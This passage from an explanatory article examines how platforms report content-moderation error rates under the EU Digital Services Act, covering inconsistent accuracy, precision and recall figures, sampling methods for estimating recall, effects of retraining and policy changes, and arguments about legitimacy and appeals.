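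| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its automated tools missed nearly half of the violations on its platform. YouTube's tools missed almost all of the violations on YouTube. If YouTube measured its three figures on the same content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a system that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate.

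TikTok's figures look far better than Facebook's, but they probably measure something different. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These are the same numbers as its recall and precision. Its recall therefore seems to be the share of known violations that software handled without a person, which would leave out violations nobody found. TikTok's accuracy figure fits this reading, because it is consistent with the recall and precision only if about 96% of the content assessed was violating.

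Snapchat's figures of 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same content. For every 100 violations, a system with 95% recall catches 95 and misses 5, and at 94% precision it also wrongly flags about 6 harmless posts. That makes 95 of 106 decisions correct, or about 90%, and counting the harmless posts it left alone would only raise the percentage. Accuracy could be 84% only if Snapchat averaged results from different systems or countries.

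Comparisons over time have similar problems. TikTok (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half, 97.6%, covers automated decisions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse.

The platforms' language breakdowns are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

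Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, without personal data. The eight platforms in the study submitted 630 million in six months. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new template lets people check the reports against this database. When Trujillo and colleagues compared the two, they found that YouTube had reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, excluding advertisements, but the database held only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. If the notices sent to users said the same, many people didn't learn that software alone had decided their case.

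Complaints provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the platforms' own sampling. Agence Europe cites Commission figures that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and 30% were overturned. Dispute bodies independent of the platforms overturned the original decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong. But nearly 50 million reversals is a lot of mistakes, and an unknown number of other users never complained.

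### How many posts a recall figure needs

Even a carefully defined figure can be imprecise. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 violations, and recall depends on those alone. The 95% margin of error for a measured recall r, based on n violations, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

With r = 0.9 and n = 100, the margin is about 0.06. After paying people to label 10,000 posts, the platform knows only that recall is probably between 84% and 96%. Narrowing the margin to 2 percentage points would require about 860 violations, which means labelling about 86,000 posts. Reporting by language multiplies the work, since each of the 24 languages needs its own sample.

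The formula also depends on correct labels. If the labellers wrongly marked 1% of the permitted posts as violations, there would be 99 false violations alongside the 100 real ones. A model that caught 90 of the real ones and ignored nearly all the false ones would appear to have a recall of about 46%. When violations are rare, having a second person check each apparent violation may help a platform more than labelling more posts.

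### Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately

A random sample also wastes labels. In the earlier example of a million posts, the model flagged 18,900, of which 9,000 were violations. A random sample of 10,000 posts would include only about 189 flagged ones, so the measured precision would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the deployer instead drew 2,000 posts from the flagged group and 8,000 from the rest, the margin would fall to about 2 points.

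This alone barely helps to estimate recall. The 8,000 unflagged posts would contain about eight missed violations, and finding five or eleven instead would change the estimate considerably. The deployer has to look where missed violations are more common. Wei and colleagues propose scoring the unflagged posts with a second classifier, grouping them by score, and sampling each group separately.

Here is how this might work if the second classifier put 900 of the 1,000 missed violations among its 50,000 highest-scoring posts.

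| Group | Posts | Violations | Posts labelled | Violations expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,900 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 952 |
| Unflagged, high score | 50,000 | 900 | 4,000 | 72 |
| Unflagged, low score | 931,100 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.4 |

The deployer estimates the number of violations in each group by multiplying the share found in the sample by the size of the group. For the high-scoring group, 72 ÷ 4,000 × 50,000 gives 900. The estimates for the two unflagged groups add up to the number missed, and recall is the number caught divided by the total caught and missed. With the same 10,000 labels, the margin of error for recall falls from about 6 percentage points to about 3.

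An inaccurate second classifier saves less work but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide every label that counts. The low-scoring group remains a weakness, since a single violation found there would represent about 233 posts.

In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The saving was smaller, between 15% and 42%, when they measured the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed from six Reddit communities. That share, called recall, was at most 10% in a politics community and at most 84% in one for legal advice. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every removal was correct.

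They also had to decide which content to count. They used all visible comments, but the law would equally allow a platform to test only posts that users had reported, which could give a very different result.

### Measuring again after a change

An error rate depends on the model, its threshold, the policy it applies and the posts being moderated, all of which can change during the six months a report covers. If recall was 95% for five months and fell to 60% in the sixth after the model was retrained, the average for the period would still be 89%.

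When Gomez and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifiers with only a new random seed, about one decision in twelve changed. Overall accuracy may hardly move, but the deployer can't know that without testing. This test takes little work if the policy hasn't changed, because the old labels are still correct and the deployer only has to run the new model on the same posts. The deployer should still draw fresh samples from time to time, because what people post changes and because an engineer who keeps choosing whichever version does best on one sample will overestimate its accuracy.

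A policy change takes more work to test because it can make the labels wrong. Suppose the forum bans requests for medicines as well as offers, and requests are about as common as offers. A model that still catches 90% of offers but no requests now has a recall of 45%, even though its weights haven't changed. The deployer has to relabel at least the posts the new rule could affect to discover this.

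### Whether accuracy is the right goal

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that research on language models in moderation focuses too much on accuracy. An accuracy score needs a correct answer for every post, but moderators often disagree, and so do judges. Of 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years, 26 had dissenting opinions. An average also hides which groups the errors affect. Huang would still worry about a system that was 99.99% accurate if most of its mistakes affected one minority.

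Huang's larger argument is that platforms limit what people can say without having been elected to do so, so they need to make their decisions legitimate by giving people good grounds to accept them. Easy cases, which are the great majority, need correct, fast and transparent decisions. In hard cases, where reasonable people disagree, the platform should give good reasons and let users take part, for example by commenting or appealing.

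Huang describes several ways a case can be hard. The facts may be incomplete. "Cheesehead", for example, is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but can be a slur against Dutch people. The rule may be vague, or two rules may conflict. Facebook once removed the well-known photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance. Occasionally a rule is clear but gives a bad result, as when Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot".

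On this view, language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users take part.

A statement of reasons gives people little protection when the moderation decision is wrong. The inhaler question is an easy case, but if the platform wrongly removes it, even a well-written notice doesn't help the member find an inhaler that evening. The platform might restore the post the next day, but only if the member appeals. Someone who receives threats that the model failed to detect is worse off still. They get no statement of reasons, because the platform hasn't restricted anything, and they have to report the threats before there is a decision to complain about.

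Huang accepts much of this, since the framework requires accuracy in easy cases. But the system must first separate easy cases from hard ones, and a model that makes a confident mistake about the inhaler post will classify it as easy. The sorting therefore needs its own measured error rate, so accuracy also matters in the part of the system that was supposed to be about legitimacy.

The reply is weaker for hard cases, where qualified people would still disagree after reading the policy and all the context. No percentage can show that the model decided these cases well, so reasons and appeals are the only protection left. They also improve accuracy in other cases, because each successful complaint gives the deployer a labelled example of a wrong flag. But the complaints process has to work, and according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's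 system for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Act.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board's research on language models in moderation covers both sides of this argument. In a consultation that opened on 1 October 2026, the Board asks how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and how companies should test and audit the models. It also asks when a case should go to a person, how appeals should work, and what platforms should tell users.

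One response came from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism. It points out that coded language can hide hateful meaning, as when people use a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". It also asks platforms to enforce their rules equally in comments, usernames and audio, and on accounts of every size. Nobody could tell whether they do from a single error rate for the whole platform.

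The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will use what it learned, so outsiders may not be able to check all of its evidence. It has not yet published its report.
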